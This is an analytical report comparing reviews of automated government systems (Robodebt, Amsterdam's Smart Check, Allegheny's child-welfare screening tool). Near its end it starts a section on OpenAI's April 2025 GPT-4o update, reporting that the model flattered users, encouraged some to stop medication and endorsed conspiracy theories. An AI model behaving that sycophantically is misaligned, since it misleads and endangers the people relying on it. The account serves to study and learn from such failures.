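In July 2023, the Royal Commission described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to keep its lack of a legal basis hidden. It also found that the bodies meant to check the government, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, had done nothing effective to hinder the scheme. Welfare fraud, which ministers had given as a reason for the crackdown, was minuscule.

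The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. After an official inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, it took up the matter under a different official and questioned 39 witnesses. In March 2026 it reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading Social Services in 2015 and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because their key admissions to the investigation cannot be used in a criminal court.

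The investigators accepted that Human Services had managed the scheme very badly, but they were looking for corruption, and most of the failures were not corrupt. They described the branch that designed Robodebt as profoundly ignorant of social security law. Its staff worked to an unrealistic timetable under heavy pressure from a deputy secretary.

### How many people, and how much money

Published figures differ mainly because they count different things. The two Federal Court judgments put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, so about 52,000 received a demand but paid nothing. The Royal Commission's figures are almost the same: A$746 million refunded to 381,000 people, and A$1.751 billion of debts written off. Adding the refunds to the write-offs would count some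 money twice because, according to the judgments, the money collected was part of the total demanded.

The department unlawfully calculated the debts of the 433,000 people, though some of them did owe money. The class action had 648,000 members, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021). The additional members were probably people who received a letter and sent in their real earnings, so any debts they had did not come from averaging.

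The 2021 settlement paid about A$112 million in compensation, so most of the A$1.2 billion headline figure must have been refunds and cancelled debts. A second settlement, approved in June 2026, adds as much as A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. If the figure was calculated that way, it overstates the cost, because the government never collected about A$1 billion of the debts. A fairer estimate is A$1.4 billion paid out, including A$751 million of people's own money returned to them.

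None of these totals includes the worst harm, the deaths. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the new settlement covers bereaved people who became mentally ill as a result. Most others who qualify can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. Payments for individual assessments should start in mid-2028 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*).

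### What a better review could have changed

Robodebt passed the first three of the four steps from review to prevention, since the legal check took place, covered the right question and found the flaw. But a correct finding cannot prevent harm if the people who decide never see it, or see it with a false explanation attached. Better legal analysis would have helped a little, because the formal advice was one hedged sentence. But Social Services' objection of January 2015 was clear, and officials got rid of that too.

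The anti-corruption investigators think that competent independent legal advice, attached to the Cabinet papers, would very likely have stopped the scheme from going ahead without new legislation. This is plausible, because Withnell had to convince two officials in another department, and misleading a lawyer who had to sign an opinion for ministers would have been riskier. However, a lawyer can only assess the scheme that officials describe, and even a good one might have approved it if the paper said that the way of assessing income would not change.

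A reviewer who ran the calculation would have been much harder to mislead. Human Services checked about 20,000 files by hand each year, and for many of these it had obtained the real pay details from employers. Running the new rule on a few hundred of those files would have shown how often it produced a false debt. Welfare advocates could have spotted the problem even without data, but the department consulted no outside group with an interest in welfare. ANU Reporter quotes Peter Whiteford, a professor who studies social policy, as saying that when he warned about averaging in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

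A legal review could also have had a worse outcome if the government had responded by changing the law to allow averaging. The woman in the example would then have received the same demand, and the courts could not have helped her, much as Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years. The change would at least have been debated in public, and the Royal Commission expected that parliament and the public would have opposed it because it would have changed people's entitlements retrospectively.

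Most of the reforms deal with how information reaches decision-makers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials include any advice on whether a budget proposal needs legislation in the papers they give ministers. It also recommended that government lawyers finalise draft advice within three months or record why not, and that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. In February 2026 the prime minister's department told the anti-corruption investigators that the rules on budget proposals and the Ombudsman were in place, and that those on government lawyers mostly were.

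The commission was more tentative about checking the systems themselves. It wanted departments to make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, but it asked the government only to "consider" a new legal framework and a body to audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle. That count excludes an unnumbered recommendation at the end of the list to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that protects Cabinet documents.

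## Amsterdam's Smart Check: approved by its reviewers, stopped after a live pilot

In 2019, as the childcare benefits scandal was coming to light, Amsterdam began designing a risk score for people applying for welfare. Its officials knew what had gone wrong elsewhere and wanted to show that a city could score applicants fairly. They assessed the legal and human-rights risks, tested the model for bias, corrected the bias they found and consulted people on benefits. They then tried the model on real applicants for a few months. The trial went badly, and the city abandoned the model before putting it into regular use.

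The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Normally a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. In more than half of these investigations, they find nothing wrong. The city wanted its Smart Check model to do the initial screening in place of caseworkers, send fewer people to investigators and choose them more accurately. The city estimated that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection by catching mistakes before they led to debts.

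### The model and its training data

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which scores an applicant by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so an official can see which facts raised the score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Amsterdam had once used a cruder scorecard that included gender, education, neighbourhood and parenthood. This time the city left out gender and nationality, and also postcodes, which can reveal someone's ethnic background. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

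Leaving out nationality does not guarantee equal treatment, because other facts, such as a history of receiving benefits, may be more common in some groups. The city also trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, points out that if officials had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. The city admitted that whether a case had been worth investigating was partly a matter of interpretation.

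The training cases also differed from ordinary applications. More than half were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of real applications needed investigating, and that the two sets differed in no other way. A score of 0.56 would then mean that an application's details had shifted the odds of a problem only slightly, from 50:50 to 56:44. With starting odds of 7:93, as in real applications, the same details would raise the chance of a problem to only about 9%. A threshold that looks reasonable in the training data would therefore flag many ordinary applications.

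### Who approved it and who objected

Amsterdam's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human-rights assessment and an AI impact assessment, among others. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all reviewed and approved the project.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed the model. The city presented it to the council in the autumn of 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that processing everybody's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to treating age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control over such systems, according to the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam.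 The city dropped age and some other inputs in response, but this could not meet the council's main objection, which was to scoring applicants at all.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, reacted similarly when he saw the plan in February 2023. He wrote to officials that correcting for nationality would not protect smaller groups. The model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and such biases would be hard to detect.

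The elected city council learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the council was being informed rather than consulted. The reviewers who approved Smart Check seem to have considered whether the city was managing the risks properly, while those who objected questioned whether the city should take those risks.

### Four ways to count the same errors

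In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators then rechecked the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results showed a clear bias against migrants and a smaller one against men, who were 14% more likely than women to be flagged wrongly.

How large the bias against migrants was, and even whom it hurt, depends on how you count. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version:

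| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those with nothing wrong | 43.88% | 25.86% |

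For every 1,000 people in each group, the model would flag 530 non-Dutch people, 177 of them wrongly, and 346 Dutch people, 137 of them wrongly. The non-Dutch are worse off by three of the four measures. The Dutch are worse off by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the Dutch people flagged had done nothing wrong.

These percentages imply that about 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 530 of the 1,000 Dutch ones had nothing wrong, so roughly 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones in this data deserved investigation. Those shares are too high for ordinary applicants, so the figures are a better guide to how the model treated the two groups relative to each other than to how many people it would flag in daily use. The figures also depend on the judgment of officials, who may have been biased.

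The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it saw needless investigations as the harm that matters and believed all groups should bear that harm equally. It thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

If the city had cut the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch people from 177 to 137 and changed nothing else, the groups would have been equal on its chosen measure. But 34% of non-Dutch people with nothing wrong (137 of 403) would still have been flagged, compared with 26% of Dutch citizens with nothing wrong. Of the 490 non-Dutch people still flagged, 28% would have been flagged wrongly, compared with 40% of the flagged Dutch citizens. The gap in false discovery rates would have grown from 6 points to 12, making a flag much stronger evidence against a non-Dutch person than against a Dutch citizen.

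No adjustment can avoid this, because the same number of mistakes is a larger fraction of 403 people than of 530. If the groups contain different numbers of correct applications, they can have equal false positive shares and equal false positive rates only if the model flags nobody wrongly. A more accurate model could narrow all the gaps that come from errors, but Amsterdam's was wrong about at least a third of the people it flagged.

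Dutch equal-treatment law does not prescribe a fairness measure either. It forbids a neutral rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to reach it. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Dutch human rights institute, concludes that a fairness measure can never replace a court's weighing of these conditions. Much depends on factors outside the model, such as what happens to people after selection and whether they have an effective way to object.

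### Reweighting and its apparent success

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. In an invented example, 50 training cases come from people with a Western nationality and 50 from people with a non-Western one, and officials judged 20 of the Western cases and 30 of the non-Western cases worth investigating. If each of those 20 counts as 1.25 cases and each of those 30 as 0.83, both groups end up with 25. The applications judged correct get the opposite weights, 0.83 for Western cases and 1.25 for non-Western ones. The model then learns from data in which origin and outcome are unrelated, so inputs that only hint at someone's origin no longer help it to predict.

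Reweighting seemed to work. Before it, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Afterwards, the two groups were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took the results as grounds to continue.

The correction caused problems that the city did not see at the time. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as expected from the arithmetic. The correction also made things worse for full-time parents, whom the model already flagged wrongly more often than other people. The city could not have noticed this because its bias analysis did not cover parenthood.

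During development, the city also ran the same bias test on its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias from the first model, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. This comparison allowed the city to state in the national register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes that claim and omits the pilot's results.

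### The pilot of 2023

Sources differ on when the pilot ran. The register lists April to July 2023, with an end date in September, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, and Openresearch.amsterdam both give April to August. Çapkurt, who teaches law at Leiden and is vice-chair of the city commission that approved the project, used the city's own final evaluation and provides the most exact numbers. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408.

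The city had built in several safeguards. The application form told people about the model and let them opt out, though nobody did. For each flagged application, a member of staff completed a six-question checklist covering the three facts that had counted most in the score, then decided whether an investigator should see the application. Officials in the childcare benefits office, by contrast, had not known why they were given a file. But Çapkurt could not tell from the published documents whether Amsterdam told the people it flagged why the model had picked them.

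The 408 flags amount to 26% of applications. At the usual 7%, caseworkers would have flagged about 110. Not all of the 408 led to a full investigation, but the number of investigations rose, although Smart Check was meant to reduce it. Lighthouse Reports blames a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants, and thinks the city could easily have fixed the problem by raising that threshold.

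The first version of the model was biased against migrants and men. In the pilot, the reweighted model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias had changed direction.

Part of the difference may have been due to chance. If 250 of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of women and men had applied, a 22% difference would mean that about 137 women and 113 men were wrongly flagged. A model that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The city would have needed about 4,300 applications, or roughly a year at the pilot's pace, to detect such a difference reliably.

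Sources disagree about whether the model found mistakes better than people did. The journalists concluded that it was no better than a caseworker. According to Çapkurt, the city's evaluation found that it selected applications more effectively than the manual process, and Openresearch.amsterdam adds that false positives fell. The journalists' numbers are hard to dismiss because the city itself ran their tests on the real data, though it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Whether Smart Check was more accurate remains unproven because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, as Lighthouse Reports notes, leaving no manually screened applications from the same months for comparison.

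### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to give up the model. He argued that it would unavoidably risk automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. De Koning and others on the team wanted more time, perhaps another year, to test and improve it. Their request was statistically reasonable, but it would have meant experimenting on several thousand more people who needed money to live on.

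Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to defend an algorithm with an enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council agreed with his decision in April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, probably by mistake, since the newsroom's own technical analysis also gives November 2023.

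The city told the journalists it had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The first figure is rough because existing staff did most of the work.

The alderman's formal reason for stopping Smart Check was that the city could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can do that, and that the city should have decided how much bias was acceptable and how to keep it low. This criticism of the stated reason is fair, but the decision to stop is easier to defend, because the model was flagging far too many people and the city could not show that it was better than what it replaced.

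### The case for pilots

All four steps from review to prevention succeeded in Amsterdam. The review took place, it checked for wrongful and unequal investigations, it found them, and the man with the power to stop the model did so. Before the pilot, the privacy officers and consultants had approved the model, and the bias test on past data had come out well. Only the pilot showed that the reweighted model flagged a quarter of ordinary applicants and had a new bias.

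Stopping was easier because it cost Amsterdam little. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and had spent about €500,000, whereas Robodebt's pilot began with more than a billion dollars of savings already in the budget. De Koning says the city wanted to find out whether the model would work, not to press on regardless. After the childcare scandal, a biased algorithm was also a much greater political danger to a Dutch alderman than a cancelled one.

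A pilot with no fixed end date is easier to abuse. An independent committee that advised on a model Rotterdam had used found it worrying that such systems stay active for years as "pilots" while becoming an important part of a city's work (El Aazani, Dechesne et al., 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). The committee wanted data protection officers to take particular care when reviewing pilots before they start. It also recommended selecting some people at random in addition to those selected by a model. In Amsterdam, a random sample would have shown how many mistakes the model missed, and sending half of the applications to caseworkers as before would have shown which method was better.

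The city also didn't need to use the model on people's real claims to learn most of this. It could have repeated the 2022 exercise with the reweighted model and new applications, again without consequences for anyone. That would probably have exposed the low threshold and might have exposed the new bias. Only a live pilot can show how officials respond to a flag, but the city had no reason to test that first.

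### The objection that a pilot cannot test

The Participation Council had told the city to stop Smart Check 20 months before the alderman did so. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, was not surprised by the result, because the council had opposed the pilot partly over the risk of discrimination. On this view, the city took another year and a half, and exposed more than 1,500 applicants to an experiment, to reach a conclusion it had already heard from the people concerned.

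The pilot supports the council's worry about bias, although the bias was against Dutch nationals rather than migrants. It doesn't test the argument about proportionality, which would apply even to an accurate and unbiased model, but the numbers support it. Out of 1,000 applicants, caseworkers would flag about 70, and investigators would clear perhaps 40 of them. The main benefit of a better model would have been to spare those 40 an investigation, though it could also have caught some mistakes that caseworkers missed. To do this, the city would have had to score all 1,000 applicants.

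De Zwart asks why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. El Aazani and colleagues judge the ethical risks of profiling to be lower when it is used to help people rather than check on them. A false positive would then mean that someone gets an unnecessary letter offering help.

### Back to the caseworkers

After dropping Smart Check, the city went back to its earlier process, in which caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, according to the city's own measurements. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, finds this part of the decision difficult. Many of de Zwart's concerns about hidden, layered biases also apply to caseworkers, and the city had made no systematic attempt to correct caseworkers' biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why we hold AI systems to a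 higher standard than people.

One answer is that the model would have done more damage at the threshold the city used. In the pilot, it was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers and flagged nearly four times as large a share of applicants. That is a reason to prefer the caseworkers to this version of the model, but it doesn't justify leaving their bias alone.

Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and has postponed it several times. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, describes how the city tries to prevent bias in handling applications. A second official checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about their religion or origin. An editing note suggests possibly adding a reference to the Smart Check analysis. None of these measures would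 reveal whether caseworkers still wrongly flag more women than men.

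## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool: reviewed in advance, still disputed

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Before launch, the tool went through an open tender, an ethical review and tests on old cases, and researchers have studied it ever since. Amsterdam gave up Smart Check after a few months of live use, but Allegheny has kept its tool for ten years. People still disagree about whether it protects children or harms families.

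### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse. It can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, which make up about four-fifths of the total, and it uses the tool only for these. During an investigation, a caseworker visits the home and questions the family, and in the worst case a judge orders the child's removal.

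A call screener takes down the allegation and the names of everyone in the household, then requests a score. The model uses the county's records on these people, which cover earlier child welfare reports, public benefits, criminal justice, and treatment for mental illness or addiction. It scores each child from 1 to 20, and the household gets the highest score.

Suppose a teacher reports that two sisters, aged 8 and 10, often come to school hungry. Under the rules in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), if the score is 12 or lower, the default is not to investigate, because both girls are at least 7. If it is 18 or higher, the default is to investigate. For scores from 13 to 17, the screener sees the number and there is no default. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence what they find.

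### Why removal stands in for harm

Nobody has a list of all the children who suffered abuse or neglect, so a model cannot learn to predict either directly. The tool instead predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, a study of a similar tool in Colorado, call placement in foster care one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The county dropped this prediction from the second version, introduced in December 2018, because a new report may have little to do with serious abuse. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe the other changes in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

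Removal is still an imperfect substitute. As in Amsterdam, the model can learn officials' bias. If officials remove poor children more readily than rich children in the same danger, tests on past cases would count the model's matching bias as accuracy. *AI Mismatches* (2025) adds that screeners mostly consider whether a child is safe now, while the score estimates a longer-term risk. A toddler left alone overnight by parents with no record is in immediate danger but may well get a low score.

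The model is also only moderately accurate. According to a 2019 county figure that Grimon and Mills cite, it scores a child who was later removed higher than one who was not about 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### The review before launch

The county called for proposals in 2014 and received 15, according to records that Beryl Lipton requested. It chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, who built the model from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. Scoring old reports showed that screeners had investigated almost half of the cases the model rated lowest-risk and dismissed one in four of those it rated highest-risk. This is a good argument for giving screeners help, but in some of those cases the screener may have heard something on the phone that the records did not contain.

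The county commissioned an ethical analysis from Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley. They found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. One member of the development team also worked at Dare's university, so the review was perhaps less independent than the county suggests. But the county published the analysis with its own reply, so outsiders could judge the argument.

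In 2016, old cases could show that the model predicted removals, but not that screeners would make better decisions with the score. The county recognised this and hired evaluators at Stanford University before the launch. It also paid a consulting firm, Hornby Zeller Associates, to study how the county introduced the tool.

### Faults the review missed

At first the tool gave a score only if the county already had a record of a child named in the report. Newborns and infants, the children most likely to suffer or die from maltreatment, often had no record even when their parents had long ones. The county corrected this after four months, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). A reviewer could probably have caught the problem on paper by working through a few typical families.

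A programming error was harder to foresee. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw in the tool's first 17 months with the correct ones. Most were equal or close, but some were far off.

Screeners made up for many of these errors. Among reports displayed with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all families for whom the tool made investigation the default, and 57% of those placed in that group by mistake.

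Screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated 58% of the families that the correct score would have put in the top group before launch, and 71% afterwards. They could correct the errors because they had heard the call and could open the same records. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that newer staff may not do as well, since these screeners had learned the job before the score existed. The county cites the study as evidence that its staff do not rely on the score too much.

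### Comparing the years before and after

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before launch with about 34,000 reported in the 18 months from December 2016. They counted an investigation as accurate if the county then took further action, such as opening a case, or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 46.6%.

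After adjusting for changes in the kinds of families reported, the evaluators estimated that the county accurately chose about 24 more children a month to investigate, out of roughly 800 it investigated. Almost all of the 24 were white. The accuracy of investigations of Black children barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.5%. The county may also have wrongly dismissed about 11 more children a month, most of them Black, though this could be chance. Part of the gain faded over time. The evaluators' conclusion, "a modest positive effect", seems fair.

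Even this modest effect may not be due to the tool alone. When the county launched the tool, it also gave screeners a larger role in the decision and stopped automatically visiting families whose youngest child was between 4 and 6. The evaluation measures the combined effect of everything that changed at that time. A randomised trial would have isolated the tool's effect, but the county decided against one, mainly for practical reasons.

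A second evaluation by the same researchers, summarised in the county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), used data from October 2019 to March 2021. Families with low scores had become less likely to be investigated, and families with high scores more likely. The share of investigated children for whom a case was opened fell by 20%. It also fell by 18% for abuse reports, where the tool plays no part, so the drop does not necessarily mean the tool was flagging the wrong families. The period included the first year of the pandemic, which makes any comparison with 2015 less reliable.

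### Race and the power to override

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated in 2022 what would have happened if the county had simply followed the score and investigated every child it rated as high-risk. When the county told them that their data contained errors, they repeated the analysis on a corrected set. These are the new results, from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*:

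| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' overrides kept the gap much smaller than the score alone would have made it. But nobody had proposed letting the score decide alone, and doing so would have meant investigating 58% of all children, probably more than the county had staff for. The gap hardly changed from the years before the tool. The first analysis had also found the score alone more accurate than the workers. With the corrected data, the score was slightly less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data are enough to tell which is better.

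The county replies that the tool has reduced racial gaps, and its 2024 review lists three studies that found reductions. The most striking result is from a 2023 study by Katherine Rittenhouse, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, which found that the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein had both helped to build the tool, although the county's summary of the second evaluation calls the study independent. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in either direction. The evidence suggests that the tool has not widened the racial gap in investigations and may have narrowed it. As with Smart Check, it is unclear whether the remaining gap is unfair, because nobody knows how often each group's reports are serious.

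Whether overrides continue to protect families depends on how free screeners feel to disagree with the score. In interviews summarised in the county's review, screeners did not know which data went into the score. Some reran it with slightly different details to work out what affected it. Some felt pressure to follow it, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Even so, up to November 2018, staff followed the default to investigate only 61% of the time.

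The county plans to improve training and tell screeners which of their overrides weaken performance. This could help them learn, but if the county evaluates overrides by whether a judge later removed the child, the feedback will teach screeners to predict removals, and they may become less willing to correct the score.

### Disability, poverty and the choices in the design

In 2023, Marissa Gerchick and colleagues published *The Devil is in the Details*, a critical analysis of the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union. They found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents, according to the AI Incident Database entry *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects*.

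Choices that look technical can have large effects. The scale divides children into 20 equal groups, so a score of 18 or more should cover the top 15%. In the data of Stapleton and colleagues, however, investigation was the default for 26% of children, including 33% of Black children and 21% of white children. This is probably mainly because one high-scoring child puts the whole household in the top group, so large families are more likely to be in it.

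The inputs raise a similar problem. A mother who sees a county-funded therapist for depression leaves a record that the model can use, while a richer mother with the same illness and a private therapist may leave none. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a related worry, that the tool could disadvantage people who have asked the government for help. They found that screeners were no more likely to investigate high-scoring families in poor neighbourhoods than in richer ones. This is reassuring about the screeners, but it does not show whether the tool gives poor families high scores too easily.

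The county responds that the alternatives are worse. Most states use checklists that staff fill in by hand. A California study, by a team that included some of the tool's developers, compared a similar model with the checklist. Of the children the model rated as very high risk, 75% went into foster care, versus 50% of those the checklist rated as very high risk. When parents, lawyers and social workers in another study objected to the tool, the county replied that their concerns did not appear justified and that researchers had not shown them the evidence on racial gaps. The county's 2024 review does not discuss disability.

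The Colorado tool, built by the same developers, leaves out disability and is slightly more accurate than Allegheny's, scoring 76% against 72% on the same measure. The comparison is not exact, because the Colorado tool was also trained on about 500,000 past reports. But it suggests that Allegheny could remove its disability-related inputs without losing much accuracy.

The county also uses a model called Hello Baby to offer early help to families of newborns. Its mistakes do little harm, as with the welfare outreach that de Zwart proposed in Amsterdam, and *AI Mismatches* points out that the model needs only moderate accuracy to be useful.

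### The Colorado trial

Allegheny had decided against a randomized trial, but Grimon and Mills ran one in Larimer County, Colorado, between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could see the score for about half of the households, chosen at random. Families who were reported again stayed in their original group. The researchers then tracked all 4,681 children through the state's hospital records, which the child welfare agency does not produce.

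Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. On an index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, the improvement was small, and chance would produce one at least that large about one time in 22. Grimon and Mills had named the six outcomes in advance but not the index. Most other ways of combining the outcomes give similar results, so the benefit is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

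The benefit came, surprisingly, from better choices among families with similar scores. Teams with the score investigated no more families overall than teams without it, and no more of the high-scoring ones. Their notes suggest that once the score had summed up a family's history, they talked more about recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have.

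The findings on race are weaker. Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and with it the difference nearly disappeared, but the trial included only 170 Black children. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly statistically significant narrowing of the gaps in harm between groups of children, but that result came from a software error. The county's summary of the Phase 2 evaluation predates the correction and still lists the fall in the racial gap in hospitalisations as significant.

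### What a trial can show that a paper review cannot

Dare and Gambrill could read the model's design and its results on old cases, but they could not have predicted that a score might help children without anyone following it, because that depended on how social workers talked to each other once they had it. A trial also separates the tool's effects from those of other events at the time. Both groups in Larimer went through the same pandemic, while the Stanford evaluators had to compare 2015 with 2020. The trial also used hospital records, which measure children's safety more directly than removals do.

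A trial cannot settle whether a county should score parents partly on their mental health treatment. The results may not apply to Allegheny either. Larimer is 92% white and richer than the national average, and teams there had to agree on their decisions.

Allegheny could have run its own trial by withholding the score for half of the families. The county was receiving neglect reports on about 1,900 children a month, so the trial would have reached the size of Larimer's within a few months, though tracking hospital visits would have taken longer. Withholding the score would not have been obviously unfair to those families, since nobody knew whether it helped.

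### Where the tool stands

The county still used the tool in October 2026. Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties use similar tools, and a 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Oregon dropped its tool in 2022. The federal government invited states and tribes to apply by July 2026 for up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 to pilot such systems.

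The US Justice Department has been looking into the Allegheny tool, according to an Associated Press report that Johnson and colleagues cite. Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into disability discrimination that has been open since 2022 and has produced no public findings. Project Milk Carton campaigns against these tools, so it would have had a strong reason to publicise any finding against the county.

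## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: tests passed and testers' doubts overruled

Allegheny's tool affects families in a single county, whereas ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model at the time, for all of them. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with whatever they said.

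Some of the results were funny. When a user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts more dangerous results, in which the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Late on Sunday OpenAI tried to reduce the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

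This review is unusually well documented because OpenAI described it twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries also interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, whose account differs from the company's on one important point.

### How the training tipped towards flattery

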